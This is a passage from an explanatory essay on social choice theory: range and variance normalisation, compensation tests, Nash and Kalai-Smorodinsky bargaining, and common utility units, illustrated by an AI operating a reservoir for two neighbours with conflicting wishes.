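The zero-one rule is at least as old as Arrow's theorem, and Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, remark that economists have criticised it almost as often as they have used it. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, gave it a proper foundation. They proved that adding up range scores is the only method that meets a weakened version of Arrow's conditions. Besides expected utility theory, their main axioms are roughly these:

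- Anonymity: if Ana and Ben swapped preferences, the social ranking would stay the same.
- Monotonicity: gaining the support of somebody who had been indifferent never counts against an option.
- Continuity: small changes in preferences don't make the social ranking jump. (The exact version is intricate, because range scores violate the simple one.)
- Independence of redundant alternatives: an option is redundant if everyone is indifferent between it and one particular gamble over the other options. What people think of redundant options must not affect how the rule ranks the rest.

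The last axiom replaces Arrow's independence condition, which made the rule ignore every option except the two it was comparing. The new axiom makes the rule ignore only redundant options, meaning those that everyone values the same as one particular gamble over the other options. Half is not redundant, because Ana values it the same as a 60 per cent chance of Lower, with Keep otherwise, while Ben values it the same as a 70 per cent chance. If Ben had scored Half at 0.4, the 60 per cent gamble would have matched it for both of them, and Half would have been redundant. The new axiom therefore lets the rule use some information about how strongly people prefer things, which Arrow's condition excluded.

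Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler derivation that shows where the equal weights come from. They require the rate at which a planner trades Ana's chances against Ben's to depend only on Ana's and Ben's preferences. Each person's weight then depends only on that person's own preferences, so the planner can't give someone extra weight for being in a minority. Independence of redundant alternatives stops the weight from varying with preferences at all, so the planner can't give Ben less weight for having bad taste either. Anonymity then makes all the weights equal. The proof needs at least three people and more than six times as many options as people. Börgers and Choo don't find this excessive, since there are probably more possible income tax codes than citizens of the United States, but the reservoir example has too few people and too few options.

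Anonymity is less harmless than it sounds, because it applies to a rule whose only input is people's preferences. Even if the AI somehow learned that Ben cared ten times as much, the rule could not use that fact.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, measure the strength of a person's preference by how much chance of their best outcome, rather than their worst, the person would give up for it. They acknowledge that counting equal amounts equally is a normative judgement, which treats people as having the same capacity for well-being even if they don't. Robbins had said that a society could adopt such an assumption on ethical grounds, and the zero-one rule turns it into a formula. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, extends the formula to people who disagree about the facts, as Ana and Ben did about the weather, by averaging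 their beliefs before adding up their range scores.

### Equal say

*Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) argues that giving everyone a scale of equal length doesn't give them equal influence. Most of its examples concern someone who is unsure which moral theory is true and has to weigh the theories against each other, but the same mathematics applies to comparisons between people.

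In one example, Sophie is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1 per cent to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. She can save her family from a murderer at the door by lying. Under the zero-one rule, the lie is as bad according to the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are according to the first. The value of saving her family is a tiny fraction of the utilitarian scale, so under this rule she must not lie, even if she gives the second theory only 0.000001 per cent.

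The human counterpart of that theory is a person who finds everything either perfect or intolerable. This person would win most disputes under the zero-one rule against someone who rates many things in between. The variance rule scales down this person's utilities, because utilities clustered at both ends have a large standard deviation.

MacAskill and his co-authors give two arguments for equalising variance. The first is geometric. We can plot a utility function over Lower and Keep as a point, with Ana at (1, 0). Anyone who is indifferent is on the diagonal, where the two numbers are equal, and has no influence on the choice. Distance from the diagonal is therefore a natural measure of influence, and for a given number of options it is proportional to the standard deviation. The second argument uses the idea of voting power. Suppose we know nothing about what the other parties want, and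 we add a tiny amount of support for one party. Variance normalisation is the only method that makes the expected benefit, as judged by that party, the same whichever party we pick.

MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that both arguments depend on choices that could have been made differently. The first argument supports the zero-one rule if we measure distance by the largest single gap instead of the usual straight line. The second supports a rule based on the average gap between pairs of options if we count how often the extra support changes the decision and ignore how much the change is worth. MacAskill and colleagues prefer variance normalisation because it follows from the most natural version of each argument, and they call the conclusion tentative.

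Stuart Armstrong, who worked on these methods with them, is less convinced. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he points out that adding a copy of an existing option changes variance scores but not range scores. This can change which option wins. Lower won under the variance rule when the options were Lower, Half and Keep. But if the reservoir has two identical valves and the AI lists lowering the water by each of them as a separate option, Ana's standard deviation becomes slightly larger than Ben's, and Keep wins.

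A defender of variance could assign each option a probability and let the two valves share one. MacAskill and his co-authors use the probabilities that the decision-maker assigned to options before learning anything about the world. But then whose preference counts for more depends partly on which options the AI expected to face, and Ben might reasonably object that the AI's expectations have nothing to do with him.

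### How a disaster on the list changes the verdict

Suppose the AI realises that it could also open every gate and flood the valley. Ana can't plough under Keep or Flood, so she scores both at 0. Ben would hate a flood. He is indifferent between Lower and a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of Keep and a 10 per cent chance of Flood, so Lower now scores 0.9 for him.

| | Ana, range | Ben, range | Sum | Ana, variance | Ben, variance | Sum |
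|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Keep | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Flood | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.7 | −1.4 | −2.1 |

Lower wins easily under both rules. Adding the disastrous option Flood to the list has therefore allowed the AI to override Ben, even though the AI was never going to choose Flood and Ben's preference between Lower and Keep has not changed.

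This has some merit. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) describes a case in which four of five children prefer that the fifth be left to die of a curable illness so that they each get 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. If we also consider outcomes in which one of the four dies, we can see how little an extra toy matters to them. Considering Flood might likewise show that Ben is fussing over something that matters little to him.

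The trouble is that another disaster would show the same about Ana. Suppose the AI could let brine into her field, and she is indifferent between Keep and a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of Lower and a 10 per cent chance of Brine. Ben thinks Brine exactly as bad as Lower. These are the range sums for four lists, with the same preferences throughout:

| Options on the list | Lower | Keep | Verdict |
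|---|---|---|---|
| Lower, Keep | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Lower, Keep, Flood | 1.9 | 1 | Lower |
| Lower, Keep, Brine | 1 | 1.9 | Keep |
| Lower, Keep, Flood, Brine | 1.9 | 1.9 | Tie |

The variance rule gives the same four verdicts. Whoever writes the list of options can decide the dispute, and here that is the AI. Removing any option that everyone finds at least as bad as another would eliminate both disasters, but it would also discard the information they gave about Ana and Ben.

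Peitler and Schlag describe two consistent ways to set the scale, and prove that each is the only rule that meets its own set of axioms. The first uses only the currently available options, so verdicts can change when those options do. The second uses everything that is possible in the setting, available or not, but someone still has to specify what is possible. They warn that a related proposal, which lets the planner specify the relevant outcomes, would allow the planner to justify nearly any decision.

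MacAskill and his co-authors also want the scale to cover more than one decision, for two reasons. Scaling each decision separately turns every choice between two options into a head count, so the AI's choices can form a cycle, as majority votes can. Separate scaling also treats every dispute as mattering equally to all parties, when some clearly matter more to one party than to another.

A wider scale has a different problem. Suppose that Ben also wants the number of stars in the Milky Way to be odd, and cares about this nine times as much as he cares about the reservoir. Nobody can change the number of stars, so this preference doesn't affect his practical choices. But if the scale covers every combination of stars and water levels, the stars take up most of it, and his gap between Keep and Lower shrinks from 1 to 0.1. Ana doesn't care about stars, so her gap is still 1, and the AI lowers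 the water even though Ben's attitude to it hasn't changed. The variance rule also gives Ana about nine times Ben's influence if the four combinations count equally. The AI can exclude the stars by considering only what it can affect, but this wouldn't exclude a flood.

### Hausman's argument

In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that the zero-one rule is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that a person's welfare consists in the satisfaction of their preferences. Weintraub (1996), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, sets out the argument in three premises:

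1. The only way to compare the satisfaction of different people's preferences is the zero-one rule.
2. That rule treats people unfairly.
3. Any adequate account of well-being must let us compare people in a way that is ethically acceptable.

It follows that welfare is not preference satisfaction.

Hausman supports the first premise by taking the theory literally. If Ana and Ben are both at the very bottom of their rankings, the world doesn't satisfy either one's preferences at all. We could call Ben worse off only by appealing to something else, such as how miserable he feels, and under the theory welfare doesn't consist in that. The same goes for the top. So the ends of the two scales must match, and their preferences among gambles fix the points in between. If a scale has no top or bottom, Hausman thinks comparison is impossible. His scale covers everything a person has conceived of, so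 it is much wider than a list of water levels.

The second premise is easy to believe. A person who is good at imagining bliss has a scale with a higher top, so they count as worse off than an unimaginative neighbour who leads the same life. And if a bacterium has preferences, going from its worst outcome to its best counts as much as going from worst to best does for a human.

MacAskill and his co-authors reject the first premise because there are other ways to normalise, including their own. This reply is weaker than it looks, because variance normalisation needs probabilities for outcomes, or at least a count of them, and neither is part of anybody's preferences. Hausman could therefore agree that it compares people but deny that it compares how satisfied their preferences are.

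A preference theorist could say instead that satisfying a strong preference is worth more than satisfying a weak one, and that one person's preferences might all be stronger than another's. Hausman challenges the theorist to say what this extra strength is, if it isn't a feeling and doesn't show up in any choice. This is a fair question, and the same one raised earlier about Ben's factor of ten.

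Weintraub holds that Hausman's arguments for the first premise fail, and that the third premise, if true, would undermine other plausible conceptions of the good. The third premise looks vulnerable, because if we had no acceptable way to compare Ana's pleasure with Ben's, we might conclude that we were ignorant, or that morality needs a separate principle for comparing people, before concluding that pleasure isn't good for them.

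In *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, List (2002) allows for such a principle. His subject is utility as a mental state, so he doesn't answer Hausman directly. He argues that even if evidence can't settle a comparison, we can settle it without being arbitrary by giving certain states of affairs moral significance. These need not be the best and worst states. Fleurbaey and Zuber, for instance, match people's utility functions at the poverty line, in both level and slope, so that when people are averse to risk, anyone below the line has priority over anyone above it. This suits a dispute about income, but it's hard to think of a water level with similar moral significance for Ana and Ben.

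An AI could also avoid the argument by using the zero-one rule as a fair procedure, without making any claim about welfare. It would then have to defend the procedure to Ben, and it couldn't tell him that he cares less than Ana does.

### Exaggeration

Normalising does stop the crudest kind of lie, which is to inflate every number. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, notes that simply adding up the utilities people report would give everything to whoever reports the highest numbers for everything. Under either normalisation rule, Ben gains nothing by multiplying all his numbers by a thousand.

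He can still lie about the shape of his preferences. When Flood is on the list, he loses if he honestly scores Lower at 0.9. Under the zero-one rule, he can instead claim that Lower is as bad as a flood and score it 0, which brings back the tie. In general, the rule rewards people for pushing middling options to one end of the scale, and they lose nothing elsewhere by doing so.

Under the variance rule, a person who widens one gap has to narrow others. If Ben scores Lower at 0, the gap between Keep and Flood falls from 2.22 standard deviations to 2.12, so he has less say against the flood. That might deter him if he had no idea what Ana wanted. Armstrong mentions a similar result, that the variance rule resists lying in certain circumstances if the liar doesn't know what the others want.

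But Ben does know that Ana doesn't want a flood, so he can safely lie about how he feels about one. His best lie is to score Keep at 1, Flood at 0.5 and Lower at 0, as if he would rather be flooded than see the water lowered. This makes the gap between Keep and Lower as large as the rule allows, 2.45 standard deviations against Ana's 2.12, so Keep wins outright. Under the zero-one rule, he could get a tie at most. Armstrong also notes that no method of this sort is immune to lying unless it ignores what people agree on or makes somebody a dictator.

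The result may still be tolerable if everybody lies. Sobel's *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* considers people who divide up goods by the zero-one rule and can misreport their utilities. The allocations that a market would produce if everyone started with equal incomes, with some constraints, are all stable outcomes. But this assumes that everyone can misreport strategically. Ana can give reasons and shade her answers to her advantage, while Ben, who doesn't understand his own attachment to the water, may not know which lie would help him.

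### When the AI doesn't know Ben's best and worst

If the scale covers only Lower, Half and Keep, the AI can learn everything that either rule needs from Ben's choices between gambles. This is the best case for normalisation when goals are opaque, but it requires the menu-based scale, which is sensitive to what is on the menu.

On a wider scale, the AI would have to know Ben's best and worst outcomes, and it can't list them if it doesn't know what he values. It could use the most extreme outcomes it has found so far, but this introduces a bias. Discovering a new extreme can only lengthen a person's scale, so the more the AI learns about Ana, the smaller the reservoir looks on hers. Ben's scale stays short because the AI knows so little about him. The zero-one rule would then favour Ben for being opaque, which is no more justified than favouring Ana for being articulate.

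The variance rule is less sensitive to a missing extreme. Suppose Ben scores half of the outcomes the AI knows about at 0 and half at 1, and the AI has overlooked one outcome, with a probability of one in a thousand, that he would score at −99. Including it would cut his influence to a hundredth under the zero-one rule and to about a sixth under the variance rule. A roughly sixfold error is still large, and the AI cannot tell from the outcomes it knows about whether it has made one.

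MacAskill and his co-authors accept that people will often have little idea where an option falls on the wider scale. They reply that they are describing what makes a decision right, which is a separate question from how to reach one in practice. An AI operating a sluice has to answer both questions. If it recorded Ben as indifferent until it learned more, both formulas would divide by zero and he would drop out of the sum. The AI would then lower the water for Ana without recording any conflict.

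## Payment and bargaining in place of comparison

The AI might do better to ask Ben for a price. He can name a sum that would make up for losing the water, without having to explain why he wants it or list the best and worst things that could happen to him. If Ana is willing to pay that sum, she can buy his agreement, and nobody has to decide which of them cares more.

Suppose Ana would pay up to £500 to have the water lowered. Ben would pay up to £200 to keep it high, but would want at least £800 to let it be lowered. Economists use "willingness to pay" for the most a person would pay for something, and "willingness to accept" for the least they would take to go without it.

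### The Kaldor-Hicks test

Economists turned to payment soon after Robbins attacked interpersonal comparisons. Their example was the 1846 repeal of Britain's Corn Laws, which had kept grain expensive. Repeal made bread cheaper and cost landlords money. According to the encyclopedia entry *Welfare Economics*, Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that the country's gain exceeded the landlords' loss only if everyone affected counted as equal in some sense. Nicholas Kaldor replied a year later that economists didn't need this assumption. They only had to show that the rest of the country could compensate the landlords in full and still be better off.

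John Hicks took up the idea, which economists now call the Kaldor-Hicks test. A change passes if the people who gain from it could compensate the people who lose and still be better off, whether or not they do. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (1939), Hicks compared judging an economy by its members' preferences to taking a temperature with an immense number of thermometers that all work on different principles. Combining the readings requires weights. Hicks saw no reason to prefer any one set, even equal weights, and Kaldor's test seemed to need no weights at all.

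At the reservoir, the answer depends on who is entitled to what at the start:

| Entitlement | Proposed change | Winner would pay at most | Loser would need at least | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben is entitled to high water | Lower it | £500 (Ana) | £800 (Ben) | Fails, so Keep |
| Ana is entitled to low water | Raise it | £200 (Ben) | £500 or more (Ana) | Fails, so Lower |

Ana would presumably not sell low water for less than she would pay for it. Each water level would stay in place if someone were entitled to it at the start. The AI can't use the test to determine who is entitled, and the fact that the water was high when the AI took over doesn't give Ben a right to high water.

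*Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* points out that Kaldor and Hicks proposed different tests. A change passes Kaldor's test if the winners could compensate the losers afterwards. It passes the version Hicks gave in 1940 if, in effect, the losers could not have bribed the winners to call it off. If the AI lowers the water from its present level, the change fails Kaldor's test because Ana's £500 would not satisfy Ben, but it passes Hicks's because Ben's £200 would not have stopped Ana.

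The two tests disagree because Ben's two prices are so far apart. His wealth limits what he can pay but not what he can ask for. Losing something he already enjoys may also bother him more than never having had it would. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, an entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, describes a similar gap in ordinary shopping. When the price of a good falls, the most a customer would pay for the cut generally differs from the least they would take to do without it, and the entry remarks that this should "puzzle and disturb the reader".

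### Wealth, and compensation that nobody pays

If Ben inherited a fortune, he might pay £2,000 to keep the water high and want even more to give it up. Keep would now win regardless of who was entitled to what, unless Ana's own price was above £2,000. Money would matter less to Ben, but he would care no more about the water than before.

Adding up pounds is therefore a way of choosing weights. Suppose there is a common scale on which an extra pound is worth three units to Ben, who is poor, and one unit to Ana. His £200 is then worth 600 units and her £500 is worth 500. If each could only bid for the level they wanted, Ana would win, although Ben's bid is worth more in units. To correct for this, the AI would have to know what a pound is worth to each of them, the comparison Robbins thought nobody could make. Hicks himself complained that earlier economists added up money values without allowing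 for the difference between rich and poor. Glick and Lozada argue that every definition of an efficiency improvement in economics is biased towards wealthy people or firms, in many cases because it depends on who owned what to begin with.

The objection is weaker if the winner actually pays. Suppose from here on that Ben would accept £300. If Ana gives him £400 and the AI lowers the water, both prefer the result to what they had, so the change is an actual Pareto improvement. If the AI only calculates that she could have given him £400, Ben loses the water and gets nothing. He would be right to say that the AI had decided Ana's £500 outweighed his £300.

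Kaldor thought that whether the landlords should be compensated was a political question, on which an economist as such had little to say. Hicks also declined to say that compensation was always due, but he worried that reforms without it had left a "roll of victims" long enough to give sound policy a bad name. He urged economists to consider each reform together with a plan for compensating the losers, and to count any production lost because of the plan. Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999) show that Vilfredo Pareto argued in an 1894 article that compensation should count only if somebody carries it out. This is the opposite of the hypothetical test, which people sometimes credit him with inventing.

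One practical reason to leave compensation hypothetical is that paying people can be expensive once we include the cost of arranging it, as Schmitz and Zerbe (2008) note in *Scitovsky Reversals and Efficiency Criteria in Policy Analysis*. A government that repeals a tariff may have to find thousands of losers and estimate what each has lost. At the reservoir there is one loser, and the AI is already talking to him, so it can't easily justify withholding payment on these grounds.

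### When a change and its reversal both pass

In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky found a flaw in the test that is unrelated to whether anybody pays. A farmer and a fisher living beside another reservoir can illustrate it. When the water is low, the farmer gets two sacks of grain and the fisher gets one basket of fish. When it is high, the farmer gets one sack and the fisher gets two baskets. Both would rather have one sack and one basket than two sacks or two baskets.

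Raising the water passes the test. The fisher could give the farmer the extra basket and still have one, as before, while the farmer would have one of each. But lowering it again also passes, because the farmer could give the fisher the extra sack. According to the test, each level is better than the other.

Scitovsky's remedy was to approve a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. Paul Samuelson replied that this still gives too much importance to how the goods happen to be shared out. He counted a change as an improvement only if every way of sharing the goods afterwards beats what was possible before, a standard few real policies would meet. Adding up what people would pay makes the problem worse. As The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law explains, Robin Boadway showed that the total can be positive both for a change and for undoing it, even if only prices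 and shares change and the quantities of goods stay the same.

Schmitz and Zerbe argue that such reversals are rare in practice, and they do not occur if relative prices stay the same. One sluice is unlikely to affect the price of anything, so the gap between Ben's two prices is a bigger problem for Ana and Ben.

### Nash's solution

If Ben would accept £300 and Ana would pay £500, any payment in between leaves both better off, and they still have to agree on one. The mathematician John Nash published a rule for such cases in 1950. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if no agreement is reached. Here that is high water and no payment. A party's gain from a deal is its utility under the deal minus its utility at the disagreement point *d*, and Nash's solution is the deal that makes the product of the gains as large as possible:

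(*u*<sub>Ana</sub>(*x*) − *u*<sub>Ana</sub>(*d*)) × (*u*<sub>Ben</sub>(*x*) − *u*<sub>Ben</sub>(*d*))

Suppose that utility is linear in money, so that each extra pound adds the same amount to a person's utility. If Ana pays *p*, she gains 500 − *p* and Ben gains *p* − 300. The product of their gains is 150 × 50, or 7,500, at a payment of £350. It reaches its maximum of 100 × 100, or 10,000, at £400.

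Nash's rule, like the earlier rule that multiplied utilities, gives the same answer if we rescale Ben's utilities. The earlier rule lacked a meaningful zero, but Nash's uses the disagreement point as one.

Nash proved that only his rule meets four conditions. Rescaling anyone's utilities must not change the outcome. No available deal may be better than the chosen one for one party without being worse for another. Parties in interchangeable positions must gain equally. Removing deals that the rule would not have chosen must not change its choice. The fourth condition prevents added options from changing the verdict, as the flood did under range normalisation, unless the new option becomes the disagreement point.

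The payment does depend on people's attitudes to risk. If Ben's utility were the square root of whatever he received above £300, the best payment would fall to about £367. Each further pound would add less to his utility than the last, so a higher payment would raise the product less. Poor people often have good reason not to gamble sums that a rich person would happily risk, so under Nash's rule they would get less for the same concession.

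Ben can also lie about his price. If he says he would take nothing less than £480, the payment rises to £490. The AI can check Ana's figure roughly against the value of a crop, but it has nothing to check Ben's against, so he can gain by lying as long as he doesn't ask for more than £500 and lose the deal. If he doesn't know what the water is worth to him, he may sell it for too little.

### Kalai and Smorodinsky's alternative

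In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed that each party should get the same fraction of the most it could have gained. At the reservoir, Ana could gain up to £200 if she paid Ben only £300, and Ben could gain up to £200 if she paid him £500. A payment of £400 gives each of them half of that maximum, so both rules give the same payment.

The two solutions differ if a local bylaw caps such payments at £350. Nash's solution is the full £350, because the product of their gains is still rising when the payment reaches the cap. Under the cap, Ben could gain at most £50, while Ana could still gain £200. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution is therefore £340, which gives each of them 80 per cent of their maximum gain. Ben gets £10 less than under Nash's solution because the cap lowers the most he could gain.

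This rule doesn't satisfy Nash's condition about removing options, but it guarantees that if the possibilities expand in one party's favour while the other's maximum stays the same, the first party doesn't end up worse off. The blog post *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* describes the rule's scale as, roughly, how much utility a party would pay to go from the default to controlling every decision. Range normalisation instead uses how much the party would pay to take control from an enemy who would always choose the worst outcome for that party.

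It is hard to say which rule is fairer, and the answer may depend on how people can break an agreement. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, asks which social norms are easiest to sustain when people can impose an outcome that violates the norm, but only at a cost to themselves. The easiest norm to sustain can be Nash's solution, Kalai and Smorodinsky's, or an equal split of the money, depending on what Tatur assumes about the means people have to impose an outcome.

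### Disputes without payment

Suppose that Ana has no money, or that Ben would be insulted by an offer. With high water as the disagreement point, Ben already has his favourite outcome, so there is no deal to make and the AI can't override him, however little he cares. With other disagreement points, the same rule gives other answers:

| If they fail to agree | Nash's solution |
|---|---|
| The water stays high | Keep |
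| The AI lowers the water | Lower |
| The AI tosses a fair coin | Toss the coin |
| The valley floods | Lower |

The coin toss remains the outcome because no option or gamble gives both Ana and Ben more than an even chance of their favourite. In the last row, Ana still thinks a flood is as bad as high water, so she gains only from a deal that includes some chance of Lower. Ben still thinks low water is far better than a flood. The AI no longer has to choose weights, but whoever chooses the disagreement point determines the outcome.

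Allowing payment can greatly change the outcome. In an example from *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, two people divide 100 tokens. One can cash them for a cent each and the other for 10 million dollars each. If they can divide only the tokens, Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule both give them 50 each, worth 50 cents to the first person and 500 million dollars to the second. Both could do better if the second person took all the tokens and paid the first. But if they bargain over the whole billion dollars and utility is linear in money, Nash's rule gives each of them 500 million. The first person could never have made more than a dollar by cashing the tokens, but gets half the money because there is no deal without their consent.

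Ben would have the same power if the AI needed his consent. His share would depend on what he could block, and only partly on how much he cared. Neither bargaining rule determines whether he has a right to block the change, which is a separate moral question.

### Threats

Anyone who can make the disagreement point worse for the other side can get a better deal. In an example of Demski's, two people must agree on how to split a dollar or it will be destroyed. One of them also threatens to destroy 20 dollars of the other's money, at no cost to himself, if they don't agree. If the victim receives *x* of the disputed dollar, the victim's gain over the disagreement point is *x* + 20 and the threatener's is 1 − *x*. Nash's rule picks the split that maximizes the product of these gains. An even split gives 20.5 × 0.5, or 10.25, while giving the threatener the whole dollar gives 20 × 1, the maximum.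 The threatener gets the whole dollar because the rule counts the 20 dollars the victim already owned as a gain from the deal. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule leaves the victim about 4.5 cents of the dollar.

Ana could do the same with a ditch. Suppose she could send water into Ben's cellar, doing £1,000 of damage at no cost to herself. If she threatens to do this unless they reach a deal, Nash's solution is for the AI to lower the water and for Ben to pay Ana £100. Without the threat, Ana would have paid Ben £400.

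An AI could refuse to count threats, but it would need a way to recognise them. *Gains from trade* observes that simple trades often have a clear default, in which each side goes home with the goods it brought. By that standard, flooding a cellar is plainly a threat. The default is less clear for a shared reservoir, where leaving the water high harms Ana's field and lowering it takes something from Ben.

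Threats can be wasteful even when nobody carries them out. In *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos study parties who invest in "guns" to improve what they would get if bargaining failed. The guns cost money, so there is less left to share. If an AI rewarded threats, it would give Ana a reason to dig the ditch.

Some proposed alternatives still require comparing different people's utilities, which bargaining was supposed to avoid. The blog post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* starts from a family of rules that calculate everyone's share as if the parties were split into two coalitions, each trying to maximise its own utility minus the other's. Subtracting Ben's utility from Ana's makes sense only if the two are in the same units.

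### Whether people prefer sums or products

In *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), Moore, Choi and Levine tested whether people prefer compromises based on adding utilities or on multiplying them. They recruited US adults online and asked them to imagine that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals. The proposals affected three groups of equal size, for example by shortening the wait for an appointment or cutting the cost of a visit. Participants picked the proposal they considered "the best compromise".

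In one scenario, a proposal saves two groups 101 dollars a visit and the third group 1 dollar, while another saves each group 51 dollars. Adding the savings favors the first proposal, 203 to 153, but multiplying them favors the second, 132,651 to 10,201. To find such cases, Moore and colleagues generated every distinct scenario in which each improvement was 1, 51 or 101. The two rules disagreed in only 162 of 19,657 scenarios. When they drew improvements at random from the range between 1 and 101, the rules disagreed about 17 per cent of the time.

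Each of four conditions had 102 participants. Some saw a bar chart whose total area showed the sum, some saw boxes whose volume showed the product, some saw both and some saw only the numbers. These are the results for the scenarios with improvements of 1, 51 and 101:

| Visual aid | Rules disagree: chose the larger product | Rules disagree: chose the larger sum | Rules agree: chose the option both favour |
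|---|---|---|---|
| Area chart | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume chart | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% | 76% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 42% |

The first two columns of percentages are based on 216 responses per condition, and the last on 132. Guessing would give 33 per cent. People favoured the product even when the chart displayed the sum. Where the rules disagreed, they also favoured the product over picking what was best for the worst-off group, and over sums with an inequality penalty of any size. The low figure of 42 per cent suggests that many participants struggled with the bare numbers.

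Moore and colleagues interpret this as support for contractualism, the view that a fair compromise is one the parties could agree to. But utilitarianism could explain it too. If people think that the first 50 dollars of savings help a group more than the next 50, they could add up the benefits and still choose 51 dollars for everyone. Moore and colleagues note that multiplying improvements ranks options exactly as adding their logarithms does. The experiment also gave every group's improvement in the same unit, so it shows how people share out dollars and days when they can compare the groups' gains. It doesn't show what they would do for somebody like Ben, whose loss has no agreed size.

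The researchers also gave the scenarios to language models from 2023 and early 2024, with written descriptions of the calculations instead of charts. GPT-4 favoured the product over the sum even more strongly than people did. But when both rules picked the same proposal in the scenarios from the table, GPT-4 chose it significantly more often than chance only if the prompt described the product. It did better on the random scenarios, while smaller models were closer to guessing throughout. These models are long out of date, so the results show only how early systems handled compromise.

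The choice of rule can matter in AI systems that combine values automatically. Moore and colleagues examined Value Kaleidoscope, a project that lists values for and against an action and adds up their support. Using the product instead of the sum would have changed the answer in 1,521 of 98,694 cases, or about 1.5%.

### A common unit

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, show that the Nash product used in bargaining can itself be understood as a sum of utilities on a common scale, so bargaining may not let the AI do without such a scale after all.

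Suppose that an extra pound always raises Ana's utility by 1, whatever else she has, and does the same for Ben. A difference of 1 on either scale then represents the value of a pound. Caradonna and Raines generalise this by allowing other standard changes to replace the pound, provided that the amounts add up, so that making a change of size 2 and then one of size 3 is the same as making one of size 5. Under their definition, a group's utility functions are comparable if some such change raises them all by the same amount, whatever the starting point.

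To test for this, we take the gradient of each person's utility, which lists how fast it rises as each feature of the situation increases. At every point, there must be some small change that raises everybody's utility at the same positive rate. (In the paper's terms, no combination of the gradients whose coefficients add up to 1 may equal zero. The test also assumes that the utilities are smooth and meet a mild regularity condition.)

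Ana and Ben fail the test if only the water level can change, because any change that pleases one displeases the other. No choice of utility numbers would help. If both can also receive extra money, there is a change they both want, and a common unit becomes possible. Caradonna and Raines prove that, given such a unit, a planner must add up the utilities if the planner treats people alike, uses only differences measured in that unit, and otherwise follows Arrow's conditions.

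But there may be several possible units, and they lead to different sums. Caradonna and Raines consider gambles over a list of money prizes, where everyone prefers more money to less. Three familiar rules then correspond to three kinds of unit:

| A standard change | The rule that results |
|---|---|
| Shift a fixed amount of probability between prizes in some way that everyone likes | Harsanyi's weighted sum, with weights that depend on the shift |
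| Shift a fixed amount of probability from the worst prize to the best | Range normalisation |
| Raise the chance of every prize except the worst by the same percentage | Nash's product, with the worst prize as the disagreement point |

The last row works because, if the worst prize has a utility of 0, multiplying the chance of every other prize by 1.01 also multiplies everyone's expected utility by 1.01. This adds the same amount to the logarithm of each person's expected utility, and adding these logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying the utilities. For groups with sufficiently varied preferences, the only other possible units are mixtures of these kinds.

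So Nash's rule does compare people, by counting equal percentage gains as equal. Caradonna and Raines show when a planner can consistently treat utilities as having a common unit. They don't claim that their units measure how anyone feels, and they leave the choice between units to further economic or moral argument.

The theory rules out some sums that look reasonable. In one example, three households have incomes of 1, 1 and 2 and spend 20, 50 and 80 per cent of them on the first of two goods. A government can raise the same revenue by taxing either good. Economists often measure a household's welfare by the income it would need to be as well off as it is now at some fixed set of prices. If the first good's reference price is twice the second's, the total loss is about 1.55 from taxing the first good and 1.31 from taxing the second, so by this measure the government should tax the second.

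Yet these money measures have no common unit, meaning a change in a household's goods that would raise every household's measure at the same positive rate. Starting from one unit of each good, adding a little of the second good is the only small change that raises the first two households' measures at the same positive rate, but it raises the third household's at only three quarters of that rate. Caradonna and Raines replace the measures with their logarithms, which do share a unit: growth of a household's whole bundle by a fixed percentage. The total losses are then about 0.65 for taxing the first good and 0.88 for taxing the second, so the ranking reverses.

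This shows that the money total lacks a consistent unit, but it doesn't prove that the government should tax the first good. The same preferences can also be measured in another shared unit, in which the standard change adds a fixed amount to the square root of the quantity of the second good. In that unit, the loss is about 0.75 from taxing the first good and 0.66 from taxing the second, so taxing the second is again the better option.

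## Rough comparisons: overriding only when every plausible weighting agrees

Normalisation, payment and bargaining each give the AI an exact rate for trading Ana's gain against Ben's loss, and in each case a different rate would be about as easy to defend. But many comparisons don't need an exact rate. In *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) gives the example of the burning of Rome under the emperor Nero. We can accept that Nero gained less from the fire than all the other Romans together lost, even if we can't put everyone's utilities on one exact scale.

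Sen had been working on this idea for almost thirty years. Economists had assumed that people's welfare was either fully comparable or not comparable at all. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (1970), Sen observed that people often make judgements that need something in between, and developed a continuum of intermediate assumptions.

### A range of weights

Suppose the AI doesn't know how much weight to give Ben, but can rule out some weights as too high or too low. It ranks one option above another only if the first has the larger weighted sum under every weighting that remains. So *x* beats *y* if

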